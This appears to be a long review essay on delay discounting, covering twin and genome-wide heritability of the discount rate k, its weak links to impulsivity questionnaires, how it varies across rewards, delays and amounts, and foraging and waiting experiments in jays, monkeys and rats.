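Each of the 11 associations is tiny. Thorpe and colleagues estimate that common variants throughout the genome together account for 9.85% of the variation in log k (the SNP heritability). Genetic scores for predicting an individual's discounting explain even less. *Genetic Propensity for Delay Discounting and Educational Attainment in Adults* reports that scores built from studies of adults explain no more than 0.5% of the variation in discounting among preadolescents.

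The same data show which other characteristics share genetic influences with k. A genetic correlation of 1 would mean that every variant affects two characteristics in proportion, and a correlation of 0 would mean that their genetic effects are unrelated. Thorpe and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −.57 between k and years of education, and −.39 between k and intelligence. A critic could therefore argue that the genetic influences on k are just the ones that affect how well people do at school.

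To test this, they statistically removed the genetic influences that k shares with education, intelligence and executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). Of k's 70 genetic correlations with other characteristics, 19 remained.

| Characteristic | Genetic correlation with k | After removing education and cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Non-planning impulsivity | .48 | .24 |
| Lack of premeditation | .33 | .27 |
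| Starting to smoke | .32 | .12 |
| Body mass index | .29 | .12 |
| Major depression | .25 | .14 |
| Attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder | .33 | No longer significant |

So k is more than a poor proxy for schooling, although schooling and cognition account for much of its genetic connection with health. None of the 11 regions passed the strict threshold after the subtraction, but seven passed a looser one. Adjusting for education may also remove part of the trait itself, since patient teenagers may stay at school longer because they are patient.

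### Why the genome figure is smaller

Twin estimates of 35% or 55% heritability and a SNP estimate of 10% can both be right, because they capture different genetic effects. Identical twins share every kind of genetic variant, including rare ones, and the same combinations of variants. SNP studies mostly capture common variants and add up their separate effects. Kettlewell and colleagues point out that for height and body mass index, most of the gap between family-based and genomic estimates closed when researchers sequenced whole genomes.

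Twin estimates may also be too high. If parents, teachers and friends treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, the formula counts any resulting resemblance as genetic. In the Australian sample, identical twins had lived together for 22.4 years on average and fraternal twins for 20.4. Kettlewell and colleagues found no sign that this difference affected their results, but years lived together are only a rough measure of how similarly twins were treated.

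They also describe small samples as the main reason for the gap. This explains why early studies found so few individual variants, but it fits the SNP heritability of k poorly, because the estimate fell slightly, from 12.2% to 9.85%, when the sample grew nearly sixfold. A small sample mainly makes such an estimate less precise. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Delay Discounting and Impulsive Personality Traits in Children* (Deng, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) found an SNP heritability of 20% in 5,548 children aged nine and ten, but the standard error of 10 points limits what can be concluded from it.

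The studies also sampled different groups. The twins in the first studies were teenagers from the general population, while 23andMe's research participants tend to be older, richer and better educated than average, so there is no reason to expect the same heritability in both.

### What these studies hold constant

Kirby's students answered the same 27 questions each time, 23andMe customers answered those questions too, and twin researchers give both twins the same task. On paper, everyone in each study faced the same horizon, choice gap and risk. These features therefore could not contribute to the variation between people, however strongly they affect k. Even if doubling the stated risk doubled everyone's k, the retest correlation could still be .83. A high correlation therefore doesn't refute the environment reading, and only experiments that change the choice can show how much the choice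 matters.

Participants' own circumstances did vary, but hardly any of these studies tracked them. Steady income, safety and access to credit can keep k stable, and so can a lasting overdraft. If k reflected only such circumstances, it would be about as stable as they are, and for most adults they change little from one quarter to the next. Escobar and colleagues interpret their 56% as evidence of trait-like differences, but acknowledge that their analysis can't identify the source of those differences.

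If circumstances keep k stable, a large disruption should weaken the retest correlation. The COVID-19 pandemic began while Romanowich and Chen were collecting data for *The effects of COVID-19 on test-retest reliability*. Retest correlations were significant for most of the study, and the nonsignificant ones mostly came immediately after the disruption. This is what one would expect if stable circumstances had kept people's ranks stable and the pandemic changed some people's circumstances more than others'. However, a nonsignificant correlation may be only slightly lower than a significant one, and frightened people may answer more carelessly. Strickland and colleagues asked their participants about COVID-19 vaccination, so at least part of their study took place in the pandemic years, yet none of their correlations fell below .78. Changes in income offer a better test because they affect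 some people and not others.

Genetic evidence has this problem too. Losing a job doesn't change a person's DNA, but genes can affect k by affecting the circumstances people end up in. Imagine a country whose banks charge nearsighted people double the interest. Nearsightedness is partly genetic, so identical twins would face more similar interest rates than fraternal twins, and their values of k would be more similar too. In that country k would be heritable, and a genome-wide study of k would find genes that affect the eye. If the banks were forbidden to charge nearsighted people more, that heritability would disappear.

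Genes may affect the discount rate, k, indirectly, through a person's circumstances. Thorpe and colleagues found a genetic correlation of −.43 between k and household income. Variants that make school easier may lead to a better job, savings and cheaper credit, which may in turn lower k. In hospital records, people whose genes predisposed them to steep discounting were somewhat less likely to be short-sighted, perhaps because they had spent fewer years studying. Nine-year-olds have no jobs or credit, so if k were heritable at that age, their own jobs or credit could not be the reason. But their parents' income would still affect them, and parents pass on genes as well as circumstances.

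Heritability is also a ratio that describes a particular population. Suppose genes contribute 2 units of variance to log k and everything else contributes 2, so heritability is 50%. If a government then gave everyone equally safe savings accounts and equally reliable employers, the second contribution might fall to 0.5. Heritability would rise to 80%, even though no genes had changed and the new environment had a large effect on k. High heritability also doesn't limit how far a change in conditions could move everyone's k at once. The 35% heritability of k among 16-year-olds doesn't show whether k reflects an expected hazard, a choice gap or a taste for the present.

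### Questionnaires about impulsivity

If k is a personality trait, it should correlate with personality questionnaires, particularly those about impulsivity. The correlations are generally weak. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* (Calluso, Tosoni and colleagues, 2015) describes earlier direct tests as inconsistent. In its own 25 participants, k was related to patterns of resting brain activity recorded about 11 months earlier, but independently of impulsivity. That sample is tiny, but *Predictive validity of delay discounting behavior in adolescence* (Isen, Sparks and Iacono, 2014), a study of 675 adolescent twins, also found no consistent relationship between discounting and trait impulsivity, although discounting was heritable.

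Unreliable measurement can't explain much of why k correlates so weakly with questionnaires. Bruder and colleagues cite a comparison of many behavioural tasks in which k had a retest reliability of .65, the highest of any task and similar to that of questionnaires. If k and a questionnaire each had a reliability of .65 and measured exactly the same trait, their scores should still correlate at about .65.

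A better answer from defenders of the trait reading is that "impulsivity" covers several traits, and the genetic results support this. In Thorpe and colleagues' data, k had a genetic correlation of .48 with a lack of planning but −.10 with sensation seeking, so a questionnaire that adds up both kinds of item will obscure the link with planning. Even that link would be hard to detect in people's scores on the two measures. If common variants explain a tenth of the variation in each measure, a genetic correlation of .48 contributes only .48 × .10, or about .05, to the correlation between the scores.

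Defenders also cite the psychologist Amy Odum's argument that discounting is a trait. As Calluso and colleagues summarise it, discounting is heritable, correlates across kinds of decision, and changes with maturity, as other personality characteristics do. The argument from maturity works only if it specifies that people keep their rank order while the average changes, as the adolescents did. Otherwise, both stability and change would count as evidence for a trait, and nothing could count against one.

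On this defence, k measures a narrow trait, something like how readily a person gives up money now for more money later, which need not have much to do with acting on impulse. This is reasonable and fits the retests. But a disposition that appeared only in questions about money would be a very small part of anyone's personality, so the defence depends heavily on whether people who discount money steeply also discount other rewards steeply.

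## Comparing one person's discounting across rewards and tasks

In 2001 the addiction researcher Nancy Petry compared how people discount alcohol and money. People with a drinking problem discounted alcohol more steeply than money, but so did people in recovery and people who had never had a problem. As Odum and colleagues point out, neither withdrawal nor addiction can fully explain the difference. Two years later, Odum and Rainaud recruited people with no gambling, drinking or eating problem and found that they discounted food about as steeply as alcohol, and both more steeply than money.

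So a person has no single k that applies to everything. Discounting could still be a trait if people who discount money more steeply than others also discount food more steeply. In 2011, Amy Odum reanalysed several of her laboratory's studies and found that they did.

The 2020 review by Odum and colleagues covers both questions. To compare steepness, they used only studies that offered money and the other reward in equivalent amounts and at the same delays. They divided the other reward's k by the sum of the two k values, so a result of 0.5 means equal steepness. The average was 0.76, which means the other reward's k was about three times the k for money, and 98% of the comparisons were above 0.5. Studies that used the area measure instead of k showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

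They also collected 86 correlations between people's discounting of money and of something else. The average was .35, and 97% were positive.

| Reward compared with money | 95% confidence interval for the average correlation |
|---|---|
| Cigarettes, heroin or marijuana | .39 to .74 |
| Alcohol | .37 to .61 |
| Food and soft drinks | .31 to .50 |
| Activities, entertainment and similar | .25 to .48 |
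| Vouchers and gift cards | .12 to .63 |
| Health or freedom | .10 to .42 |
| Sex | .04 to .26 |

These intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treated the 86 correlations as independent when they came from only 38 studies. But the link is real, since Odum and colleagues calculate that at least 16,464 unpublished null results would be needed to make the average indistinguishable from zero. Publication bias could still have inflated the .35.

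A correlation of .35 is modest. Someone who discounts money more steeply than the median person has about a 61% chance of being above the median for another reward too, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field*, a reply to critics who doubted that k generalises, correctly argues that how a person discounts one reward provides information about how they discount others, but it doesn't provide much.

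### Person, task and interaction

The two findings are compatible because they concern different parts of k. The logarithm of a person's k in a given task can be written as

log k = overall average + person term + task term + interaction + error.

The person term is how far someone's discount rate is above or below average in every task, and the task term is how far a task raises or lowers everyone's discount rate. The interaction is any further difference specific to one person in one task that would reappear if that person took the same test again. The table gives invented values of k, per month, for three people.

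| Person | Money | Food | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Changing from money to food triples everyone's k, which adds the same amount to each person's log k. The ranks stay the same, and the correlation between log k for money and log k for food is 1. Changing from money to cigarettes also triples k for A and C, but multiplies it by 27 for B, the only smoker. Adding one fixed amount for cigarettes and another for B cannot produce this pattern, so it requires an interaction between person and reward.

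In the first two columns, the person term accounts for 73% of the variance in log k and the task term for 27%. If food had multiplied everyone's k by a thousand, the task term would account for 94%, although the three people would still differ by the same amounts. Whether k appears mostly personal or mostly situational therefore depends on which tasks the researcher chose.

Under the trait reading, the person term must be large compared with the interaction, but the task term can be any size. Under the strict environment reading, the task term must account for nearly all the variation once people's circumstances are equal. Under the learned-expectation reading, general experience of broken promises can produce a person term, and experience with particular rewards can produce an interaction.

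A large interaction is hard to explain with a general trait, but it doesn't necessarily support an environmental explanation. B may have a lasting disposition that concerns only cigarettes, or may face a different situation from A and C whenever the question is about cigarettes.

Published averages allow a rough estimate of how much each term contributes to the variation between people in a typical task. The correlation between two different rewards reflects only the person term, which therefore accounts for about 35% of the variation. The correlation between two tests with the same reward reflects both the person term and the interaction. Gelino and colleagues' pooled retest correlation was .67, which leaves 32% for the interaction and 33% for error. By this estimate, how a person responds to a particular reward accounts for about as much of the variation as their general patience.

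The two averages come from different studies, so the estimate could easily be off by ten points. Questions about food may also produce noisier answers than questions about money, so some of the apparent interaction may be error. Ballard, Luckman and Konstantinidis (2023) warn in *A systematic investigation into the reliability of inter-temporal choice model parameters* that error in fitted parameters can bias conclusions based on them.

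Direct evidence also points to a substantial interaction between person and kind of reward. *A Generalizability Study of Time Discounting* divided the variance in people's choices among persons, kinds of reward, amounts, delays and their interactions. The interaction between person and kind of reward accounted for more variance than any other source, including differences between persons. *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards* measured how often people chose to wait for more money, more followers or more "likes". Within one kind of reward, their scores for small, medium and large amounts all correlated above .70. Between kinds, the correlations were only .35 for money and followers, .45 for money and likes, and .60 for followers and likes. Careless answers would weaken all of these correlations, so they can't easily explain why those between kinds were so much weaker.

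Some of the interaction comes from what people find tempting. *The Use of Nonmonetary Outcomes in Health-Related Delay Discounting Research* describes a study in which people rated how tempting they found beer, candy and chips, and discounted each more steeply the more it tempted them. In *Hoarders Only Discount Consumables and Are More Patient for Money*, people with stronger hoarding tendencies showed a larger gap between their patience for money and their patience for pens and snacks. The study had only 38 participants, but it is a clear case in which a single k for money would misrepresent the person.

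How steeply people discount relative to one another seems to change much less when the place changes than when the reward does. Twenty people with gambling problems answered questions about money in a betting facility and, about a week apart, in an ordinary place such as a coffee shop. They discounted more steeply in the betting facility, but Odum and colleagues calculated from the published data that the two sets of scores correlated at .88.

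Experiments with rats help test explanations that rely on savings or trust in the experimenter. *Discounting of Food and Water in Rats Shows Trait- And State-Like Characteristics* (Haynes, Galizio and colleagues, 2021) found a moderate positive correlation between rats' discounting of food and of water. Laboratory rats have no savings and live in much the same conditions, so some of the consistent differences between individuals probably don't depend on differences in circumstances. Each rat's discounting also varied a great deal from session to session.

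In people, the general component of discounting may not extend far beyond money. *Measuring time and risk preferences* found that people's estimated discount rates and risk attitudes were very stable and matched their reported financial decisions, but were largely uncorrelated with their decisions in other areas of life.

### A drink now and money later

The best-known evidence against a general trait comes from Koji Jimura and colleagues, who compared how the same people discounted money and real liquid rewards. They found no correlation between the two kinds of discounting and concluded in 2011 that they were independent.

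Odum and colleagues object that the comparison included only 20 people. With so few people, a true correlation of .35 would reach statistical significance only about a third of the time, and an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true one as high as .44. Jimura's result is therefore no reason to reject the review's average.

But another of Jimura's results supports a large interaction. When participants repeated the tests, their scores correlated at .92 for the liquid and .84 for money. With measures this reliable, two tests of the same disposition should correlate at about √(.92 × .84), or .88. Even a true correlation of .44 would be only half of that, so much of the stable difference between people in how they discounted the drink must have been specific to the drink or to how they waited for it.

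Participants drank the liquid during the session, so the waits for it had to be much shorter than the waits for money. This difference in delay is a more likely reason for the weak correlation than the fact that the money was imaginary. *Delay Discounting of Real and Hypothetical Rewards* (Madden, Begotka and colleagues, 2003) tested the same people with real and imaginary money at delays from six hours to a year and found no significant difference in how steeply they discounted the two.

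### Seconds and days

Lukinova, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Time preferences are reliable across time-horizons and verbal versus experiential tasks*, used money as the reward throughout and varied the delay. They asked 63 students in Shanghai to choose between four coins immediately and a later amount that was usually larger. In one task the delays ran from 3 to 64 seconds, and students who chose to wait had to watch a clock until the coins arrived. In another they ran from 3 to 64 days, and the researchers paid out one randomly chosen answer. A third task used seconds again but replaced the written offers with tones, in which a higher pitch meant more coins and a slower pulse meant a longer wait.

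Discount rates, measured as log k, correlated at .79 between the two tasks with delays in seconds, and at .61 between the written tasks with delays in seconds and in days. When both the timescale and the form of the offer changed, the correlation was .40. Correcting for noise raised the weakest rank correlation only from .36 to .39, so noise explains little of the decline.

The task term was very large. For the typical student, a reward lost half its value in 34 seconds in the written task with short waits, and in 28 days in the task with long waits. In the same units, the first k is about 72,000 times the second. When Lukinova and colleagues adjusted for the lower value of the coins in the short task, the ratio halved, but it was still more than ten times the gap between the most and least patient of Myerson and Green's twelve students. They note that an earlier experiment with 16 people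 found a difference of about the same size.

The students may have looked only at the numbers and ignored the units. To test this, the researchers gave another group one task in days and one in weeks. If these students had ignored the units, they would have discounted one week as much as one day. After conversion to days, their average k was about the same in both tasks, and their k values in the two tasks correlated at .92. This largely rules out the explanation for days and weeks, but it could still hold for days and seconds, which people have far less practice converting.

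Sitting in front of a clock may also have a cost that waiting for a bank transfer does not. Lukinova and colleagues doubt this, because the cost would have to happen to be close to the number of seconds in a day. But a student who valued time at about the fee for taking part, and expected to leave sooner by not waiting, would show roughly the observed k. In the written task with short waits, ten coins were worth half a yuan. The fee was 30 yuan an hour, which makes 34 seconds worth 0.28 yuan, slightly more than half the value of the coins.

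This calculation fails in the task with tones, however. Its coins were worth twice as much, so the student should have waited about twice as long, but the typical half-value time fell to 21 seconds. The tones may have been unpleasant or confusing, but the value of time can't be the whole explanation.

Lukinova and colleagues prefer the explanation that people judge each wait against the others on offer. They found some evidence for it in the first four trials after students switched tasks. Students were more willing to wait for seconds at first, as though 30 seconds seemed short after questions about 30 days, but this soon wore off. If k can change with a new range of delays within a few trials, its level is mostly a feature of the task. But the students' ranks stayed fairly stable when the delays changed, which the task alone can't explain.

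People's rank order in discounting may be less consistent in other comparisons. In *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification*, people completed a task with delays they actually sat through and a survey of 12 hypothetical choices. They differed widely from one another on both, but the study describes willingness to wait in the two as dissociated.

### Larger sums and losses

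The magnitude effect, which Myerson and Green's students showed with two amounts, is mainly an effect of the task. It also occurs with food, which people discount more steeply when the amount is small. In the social media study, discounting of different amounts correlated above .70, so people largely kept their ranks when the amount changed, as they should if discounting is a trait.

The effect is already a problem for the hazard accounts, which can explain it only if people trust larger promises more. In *On Four Types of Devaluation of Outcomes Due to Their Costs*, Białaszek, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2019) had the same people discount money for delay, uncertainty, effort and having to share it. People discounted larger amounts less steeply for delay, but more steeply for uncertainty. If people discounted delayed money only because it might not arrive, larger amounts should have made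 discounting steeper in both cases.

People also discounted larger amounts less steeply when the rewards required effort. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the effect arises because chances to gain large sums are rare. Rarity lengthens the choice gap, which explains a lower k for delay, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same effort should reduce the value of a large reward by a smaller proportion.

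People who dislike uncertainty also don't reliably discount delay more steeply. Green and Myerson conclude that delay discounting and probability discounting are relatively independent across individuals. In *How do trait self-control constructs and discounting relate to each other*, a study of 8,453 people, an exponential discount factor and a measure of risk aversion correlated at only −.09. These findings are weaker evidence against the hazard accounts than the opposite magnitude effects are, because the hazard accounts tie k to how risky people think waiting is, not to how much they dislike risk.

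People usually discount a delayed loss less steeply than a delayed gain of the same size, which is called the sign effect. Market interest rates don't explain this. Someone who pays 20% a year on a debt saves that interest by receiving $100 today rather than later, and incurs the same interest by having to pay $100 today, so k should be the same for gains and losses. A hazard can explain the difference, because a promised payment is more likely to fall through than a bill is to go away.

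People's rank order on k may also differ between gains and losses. In *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?*, a tendency to imagine the worst correlated with a higher k for gains (.24) and a lower k for losses (−.22). This makes sense if such people want money safely in hand and unpleasant payments over with. But the study compared k with more than twenty scales, so one or two correlations of this size could be due to chance.

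Discounting of gains and losses does seem to have something in common, because both vary with age. *Age, income and the discounting of delayed monetary losses* (2025) tested 594 adults with losses from $150 to $30,000 and found that older participants discounted them less steeply. Green, Fry and Myerson's early study had found that older adults also discounted gains less steeply than young adults.

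### Perishable food and invested money

Tannira and Bettencourt expected people to discount food more steeply than money because food spoils and money can earn interest, but both facts should have the opposite effect. A questionnaire fixes the later payment at, say, $200, so only the sooner payment can earn interest, which makes it more attractive and should raise k for money. A pizza promised for next month will presumably be fresh when it arrives, while surplus pizza accepted today will spoil, so perishability should make people more willing to wait for food.

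Odum and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Holt and colleagues in which people discounted more perishable goods more steeply. Participants may have misunderstood the offer and imagined the promised food getting older during the wait. They discounted gift cards for food less steeply than the food itself but more steeply than money, even though gift cards don't spoil.

Inflation has a clearer effect because it reduces what a fixed later payment can buy. During a period of economic instability in Thailand, people discounted 10 kg of rice about as steeply as 200 baht, and 100 kg of rice less steeply than 2,000 baht. In Poland, people discounted the old złoty, which had high inflation, more steeply than the new one. Among comparisons of rewards, these results are the best evidence for the environment reading, because economic conditions correctly predict when the usual difference between food and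 money discounting will shrink or reverse.

The choice gap is a worse explanation. It implies that people should discount frequent rewards most steeply, but they discount health more steeply than money even though they rarely receive offers of better health. Odum's laboratory found that smokers discounted cigarettes more steeply than food, but another study found no difference between cigarettes and chocolate. The choice gap also predicts too large a difference between money and other rewards. Even if a chance to gain $100 came once a month, meals would come about ninety times as often, whereas the typical k for other rewards is only about three times the k for money.

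Odum and colleagues attribute the difference partly to rewards losing value over time and partly to people expecting to want them less. Pizza was the most common favourite food among their student participants, and people eat less of it as they get older. About 70% of smokers want to quit, so a smoker may reasonably place little value on cigarettes they would receive in ten years. When participants in another study named what they would buy with each sum, such as a dinner with friends or a tuition payment, they discounted those purchases about as steeply as money. But the questions gave each purchase's dollar value, which may have led people to treat the purchases as money.

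Fading desire explains the difference in discounting between food and money better at delays of years than at delays of days. A taste for pizza that declines over decades barely lowers the value of a pizza due next week, so this explanation predicts hardly any difference at short delays.

Some of the difference may be unrelated to delay. When both options are immediate, people choose the larger amount of food less consistently than the larger amount of money, perhaps because they can eat only so much. Fitting a formula in which only delay reduces value can make this inconsistency look like impatience. People are also less consistent with money when the amount is vague. In one experiment by Odum's laboratory, people chose the larger of two immediate sums 238 times out of 240 when the sums were in dollars, and 216 times when they were in handfuls of quarters. They also discounted the handfuls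 more steeply.

Access to credit is a more promising environmental explanation. Being able to borrow and save should keep a person's k for money near the market interest rate, but people can't borrow against a promised meal, so their k for food can reflect their own impatience. If so, people should discount food more steeply than money, the two rates should be only weakly correlated, and the gap should be smaller among people who can neither borrow nor save. One early result counts somewhat against this, because people dependent on opioids discounted heroin far more steeply than money even though many of them presumably had little access to credit. But heroin is an unusual good, and a fairer test would compare ordinary food and money among people with and without a bank account.

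## Experiments on foraging and waiting in animals

A laboratory pigeon has no savings or credit, and the experimenter sets every interval: the wait before food, the wait after it and the time until the next choice. Researchers can therefore change the choice gap directly instead of inferring it from a person's circumstances. Animals also discount much faster than people. For the median student in Myerson and Green's study, $1,000 lost half its value when delayed by 30 months, whereas for monkeys, rats and pigeons a reward typically loses half its value within seconds. Such steep discounting is puzzling in animals whose wild relatives hoard food and travel a long way to good feeding sites.

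Kagel, Green and Caraco (1986), in *When foragers discount the future*, asked whether such discounting is an adaptation, meaning a sensible response to the uncertainty of an animal's natural surroundings, or a constraint, meaning a built-in limit that leaves the animal with less food. Foraging models based on average rates of energy gain often failed to predict what animals chose. Kagel and colleagues gave the most weight to a preference reversal that Green and colleagues had reported in animals in 1981. They thought adaptation possible but could not rule out a constraint. Either would look like a fixed disposition in a single experiment, so later researchers began to vary the situation.

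### The same food in two layouts

In 2001 the behavioural ecologists Stephens and Anderson gave blue jays two versions of a choice, with the same amounts of food at the same times in each. *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules* later analysed the experiment. In the first version, a jay waited through a pause, then chose between a small meal soon and a larger one later. The second version imitated a patch, a clump of food that an animal can keep feeding on or abandon. The jay got the small meal first, then could either leave, which started the pause before the next patch, or stay for the rest of the larger meal.

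Always leaving the patch is economically the same as always choosing the small meal, and always staying is the same as always choosing the large one. But the jays looked impulsive in the two-way choice, where the immediate consequences strongly influenced their decisions, while in the patch they behaved much as they should to get the most food in the long run.

Stephens and Anderson suggested that the birds followed one short-sighted rule in both layouts. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* explains that the animal considers only the period up to its next food and picks the option that gives more food per second in that period. The table gives pellets per second for an invented example with a 30-second pause, a small meal of 2 pellets after 5 seconds and a large meal of 4 pellets after 20 seconds.

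| What the bird counts | Small meal, or leave | Large meal, or stay |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice, up to the next food | 2/5 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Patch, up to the next food | 2/35 = 0.06 | 2/15 = 0.13 |
| Either layout, the whole round | 2/35 = 0.06 | 4/50 = 0.08 |

A bird following the rule takes the small meal in the two-way choice, losing 29% of its possible intake, but correctly stays in the patch. A bird that leaves the patch must wait through the pause before it eats again, so even a short-sighted rule includes the pause. In the two-way choice, the pause comes after the food, so the rule leaves it out.

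The rule works in the patch whatever the exact numbers. Two extra pellets in 15 seconds raise the average rate of a round that otherwise yields 2 in 35 seconds, because adding pellets at a rate above the average raises the average. Comparing the two short-term rates therefore always gives the right answer about staying. This is why impulsive rules are called ecologically rational. They do well in the kind of choice in which they evolved, even though they do badly in a task that psychologists invented.

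The evidence supports the contrast between layouts better than it supports this explanation. In *Choice and context*, Stephens and McLinn (2003) tested the single rule with captive blue jays, and the results did not support it. Carter and Redish (2016) reported that rats also value time differently in a foraging task than in an economically equivalent discounting task.

Blanchard and Hayden (2015), in *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, found a similar contrast within single sessions. In two-way choices between amounts of fluid, their four rhesus monkeys had k values from 0.38 to 0.77 per second, so a delay of 1.3 to 2.6 seconds halved a reward's value. In the patch task, the first sip was 333 microlitres and came after 0.6 seconds, and each further sip was about 22 microlitres smaller. Leaving the patch brought the sips back to full size, but the monkey first had to wait 4.8,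 8 or 12.8 seconds without a drink.

A monkey with a k of 0.5 per second should be very reluctant to leave. If leaving takes 8 seconds, the task adds another second between trials, and the monkey considers only its next sip, then a full sip almost ten seconds away is worth only 57 microlitres. The monkey should therefore stay until the sips have shrunk to about 75 microlitres, although it would maximise its intake by leaving when they fall to roughly 150. Blanchard and Hayden's own calculation included later sips and also predicted that the monkeys would stay much too long. All four left far earlier than their k implied. Optimal foraging theory, which had no adjustable parameters, predicted their behaviour better.

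The monkeys worked for fluid on a scale of seconds in both tasks, yet k measured in one task poorly predicted their waiting in the other. A defender of the trait reading can accept that k varies between tasks, as it does between food and money, but these results are harder to explain because the two tasks were so similar. If k measured how much a monkey minds waiting, it should at least have carried over to another waiting task in the same session.

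Blanchard and Hayden also found that a monkey did not reliably stay longer in the patch on days when its k was higher. This is weaker evidence, since daily fluctuations may be noise. The differences between monkeys point slightly the other way, since the two with the highest k also overstayed most relative to the optimum. Four monkeys are far too few to establish a rank order, but the results don't show that k and overstaying ranked them differently.

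### The wait after the reward

The patch experiments suggest that animals can be good at maximising their rate of intake, which lends some support to deriving k from the choice gap. But the formula k = 1/m assumes that the animal takes account of m, the wait between receiving a reward and choosing again, and animals largely neglect this wait. *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, a review, calls this neglect the crucial observation against long-term rate maximisation and lists more than a dozen studies that found it.

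In the standard animal task, experimenters usually lengthen the wait after the smaller, sooner reward so that every round takes the same time. The larger reward then always gives more food per minute, so an animal that maximised its long-term rate would choose it every time and have a discount rate (k) of zero. Most animals sometimes choose the smaller reward, a sign that they neglect the wait that follows it.

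Blanchard, Pearson and Hayden studied the problem in monkeys in 2013. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes their two tasks. In the standard task, the waits before and after the reward added up to six seconds. In the other, the wait after the reward was the same whichever reward the monkey chose, and the researchers varied it from 0 to 10 seconds. This second task comes close to manipulating m directly. If another second passes between trials, raising the wait from 1 to 10 seconds should lower k from 0.5 to 0.09 per second.

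The researchers assumed that the monkeys were maximising their long-term reward rate and estimated how long the monkeys thought the wait was. The estimate was shorter than the true wait in the standard task and at every wait length in the other task. A monkey that underestimates the wait (m) behaves as if it had a high discount rate (k), even if it doesn't mind waiting at all. When the researchers marked the end of the wait with a small extra reward, the monkeys discounted less.

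Pearson, Hayden and Platt (2010), in *Explicit information reduces discounting behavior in monkeys*, had earlier made the wait visible. Two monkeys chose between bars on a screen, each with a coloured stripe that showed the amount of juice. The length of bar above the stripe showed the wait before the juice, and the length below it showed the wait afterwards. In the ordinary version, the screen went blank once the juice came, and the monkeys' k values were 0.48 and 0.22 per second. In the cued version, the rest of the bar kept shrinking until the trial ended. With such cues, k fell to about 0.1 per second or less, and the delay that halved the juice's value rose from 2–5 seconds to roughly 10–20.

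The monkeys had practised the ordinary version until their choices were stable, so more practice is unlikely to explain the fall in discounting. Discounting also became steep again when the cues were removed. It did not change while the researchers alternated cued and uncued blocks within a session, and fell only once every block had cues. This suggests that the monkeys learned about the situation as a whole over several sessions. The learned-expectation reading predicts this kind of adjustment, which took only days.

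Despite their high k in the ordinary version, the monkeys still earned 89% and 92% of the juice on offer, compared with 96% and 93% with full cues. An animal with so little to gain has only a weak incentive to learn about the second wait.

*Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* offers another explanation for why animals neglect the delay after a reward. In its model, precise timing takes mental effort, so an animal times an interval carefully only when it has some control over the outcome. It has that control while waiting for the reward but much less afterwards, so it times the later delay poorly and underestimates it. The model reproduces the monkeys' errors, though a simple failure to learn would produce similar ones.

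Underestimating m cannot be the only departure from long-term rate maximisation, because animals also prefer variable waits to fixed ones. In *Isolating the delay component of impulsive choice in adolescent rats*, rats chose between waiting 10 seconds for sweetened water and waiting either 2 or 18 seconds at random. Both options gave the same amount after the same average wait, and the interval after the reward was fixed, so the long-term rates were equal. The rats soon preferred the variable option. Bateson and Kacelnik discuss a different currency that would explain this, in which an animal calculates the rate for each reward separately and then averages them. The variable option then scores (1/2 + 1/18)/2, or 0.28 rewards per second, and the fixed one scores 0.10.

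So k = 1/m fails if m is the interval on the experimenter's clock. A weaker version could still be true, in which k depends on the wait as the animal perceives it. The display affects that perception, so k still depends on the environment, but nobody can calculate it from the schedule alone.

### Interruptions and onlookers

Animals may be impatient because food in the wild often disappears before they can eat it, as the hazard accounts hold. Henly and colleagues studied the question of interruptions in blue jays in 2008. According to Tannira and Bettencourt, this line of work in behavioural ecology has often found the risk too weak to explain how impulsive animals are.

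If the highest k in Blanchard and Hayden's experiment, 0.77 per second, is an expected hazard, that monkey expected a 43% chance of losing its drink during a one-second wait. Yet it had just completed 10,067 training trials in which the drink always came. In Sozou's model, every second of waiting without a loss adds a second to 1/k. Even at one second per trial, the training should have brought k down to 0.0001 per second, less than a seven-thousandth of the measured value. A hazard learned in the task therefore can't explain the monkey's choices. They might still reflect a hazard its ancestors faced, but then k would be fixed in the individual.

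The presence of other birds can affect a bird's willingness to wait. In *Social influences on delayed gratification in New Caledonian crows and Eurasian jays*, each bird chose between a poor reward at once and a better one later. All five Eurasian jays reliably waited when they were alone, but none did when another bird was there. One jay, Godot, waited in 13 of 16 trials alone and in only 7 with a competitor present. The jays also became less consistent in front of birds that were not competitors, so the risk of theft does not seem to fully explain the change. All six New Caledonian crows, by contrast, waited in nearly every trial, whoever was present.

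### Species and individuals

If two species behave differently in the same apparatus, the difference must come from the animals. In 2005 Stevens and colleagues gave common marmosets and cotton-top tamarins, which are closely related and similar in size, a choice between two pellets immediately and six after a delay. The marmosets were willing to wait about 14 seconds on average and the tamarins about 8, which corresponds to k values of around 0.14 and 0.25 per second.

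Stevens and colleagues explained the difference by diet. Marmosets eat a lot of tree gum, which they get by gouging bark and waiting for the gum to flow, while tamarins rely more on insects, which escape if a hunter hesitates. On this view, k is a disposition shaped by past environments, so the species differ because of those environments and not because of the present choice. However, the comparison is a single observation, and the two species differ in many ways besides diet.

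The toutouwai, a New Zealand songbird that burns energy quickly and hunts moving prey, roughly fits the same pattern. *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* tested wild birds by placing a better reward further away, much as they might find food naturally. Some still took the nearer reward throughout, so the artificial layout of laboratory tasks cannot explain all impulsiveness in animals. But individual birds differed widely in how far they would go for the better reward, and diet cannot easily explain differences within a species.

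Such differences are also common and lasting among laboratory rats. Kirkpatrick, Marshall and Smith's *Mechanisms of Individual Differences in Impulsive and Risky Choice in Rats* describes an experiment in which rats chose between one pellet after a short delay and two after 30 seconds. All the rats' choices shifted as the short delay changed from 2.5 to 30 seconds, but the more impulsive rats generally stayed more impulsive than the others. Cronbach's alpha, the measure of consistency, was .91 out of a possible 1.

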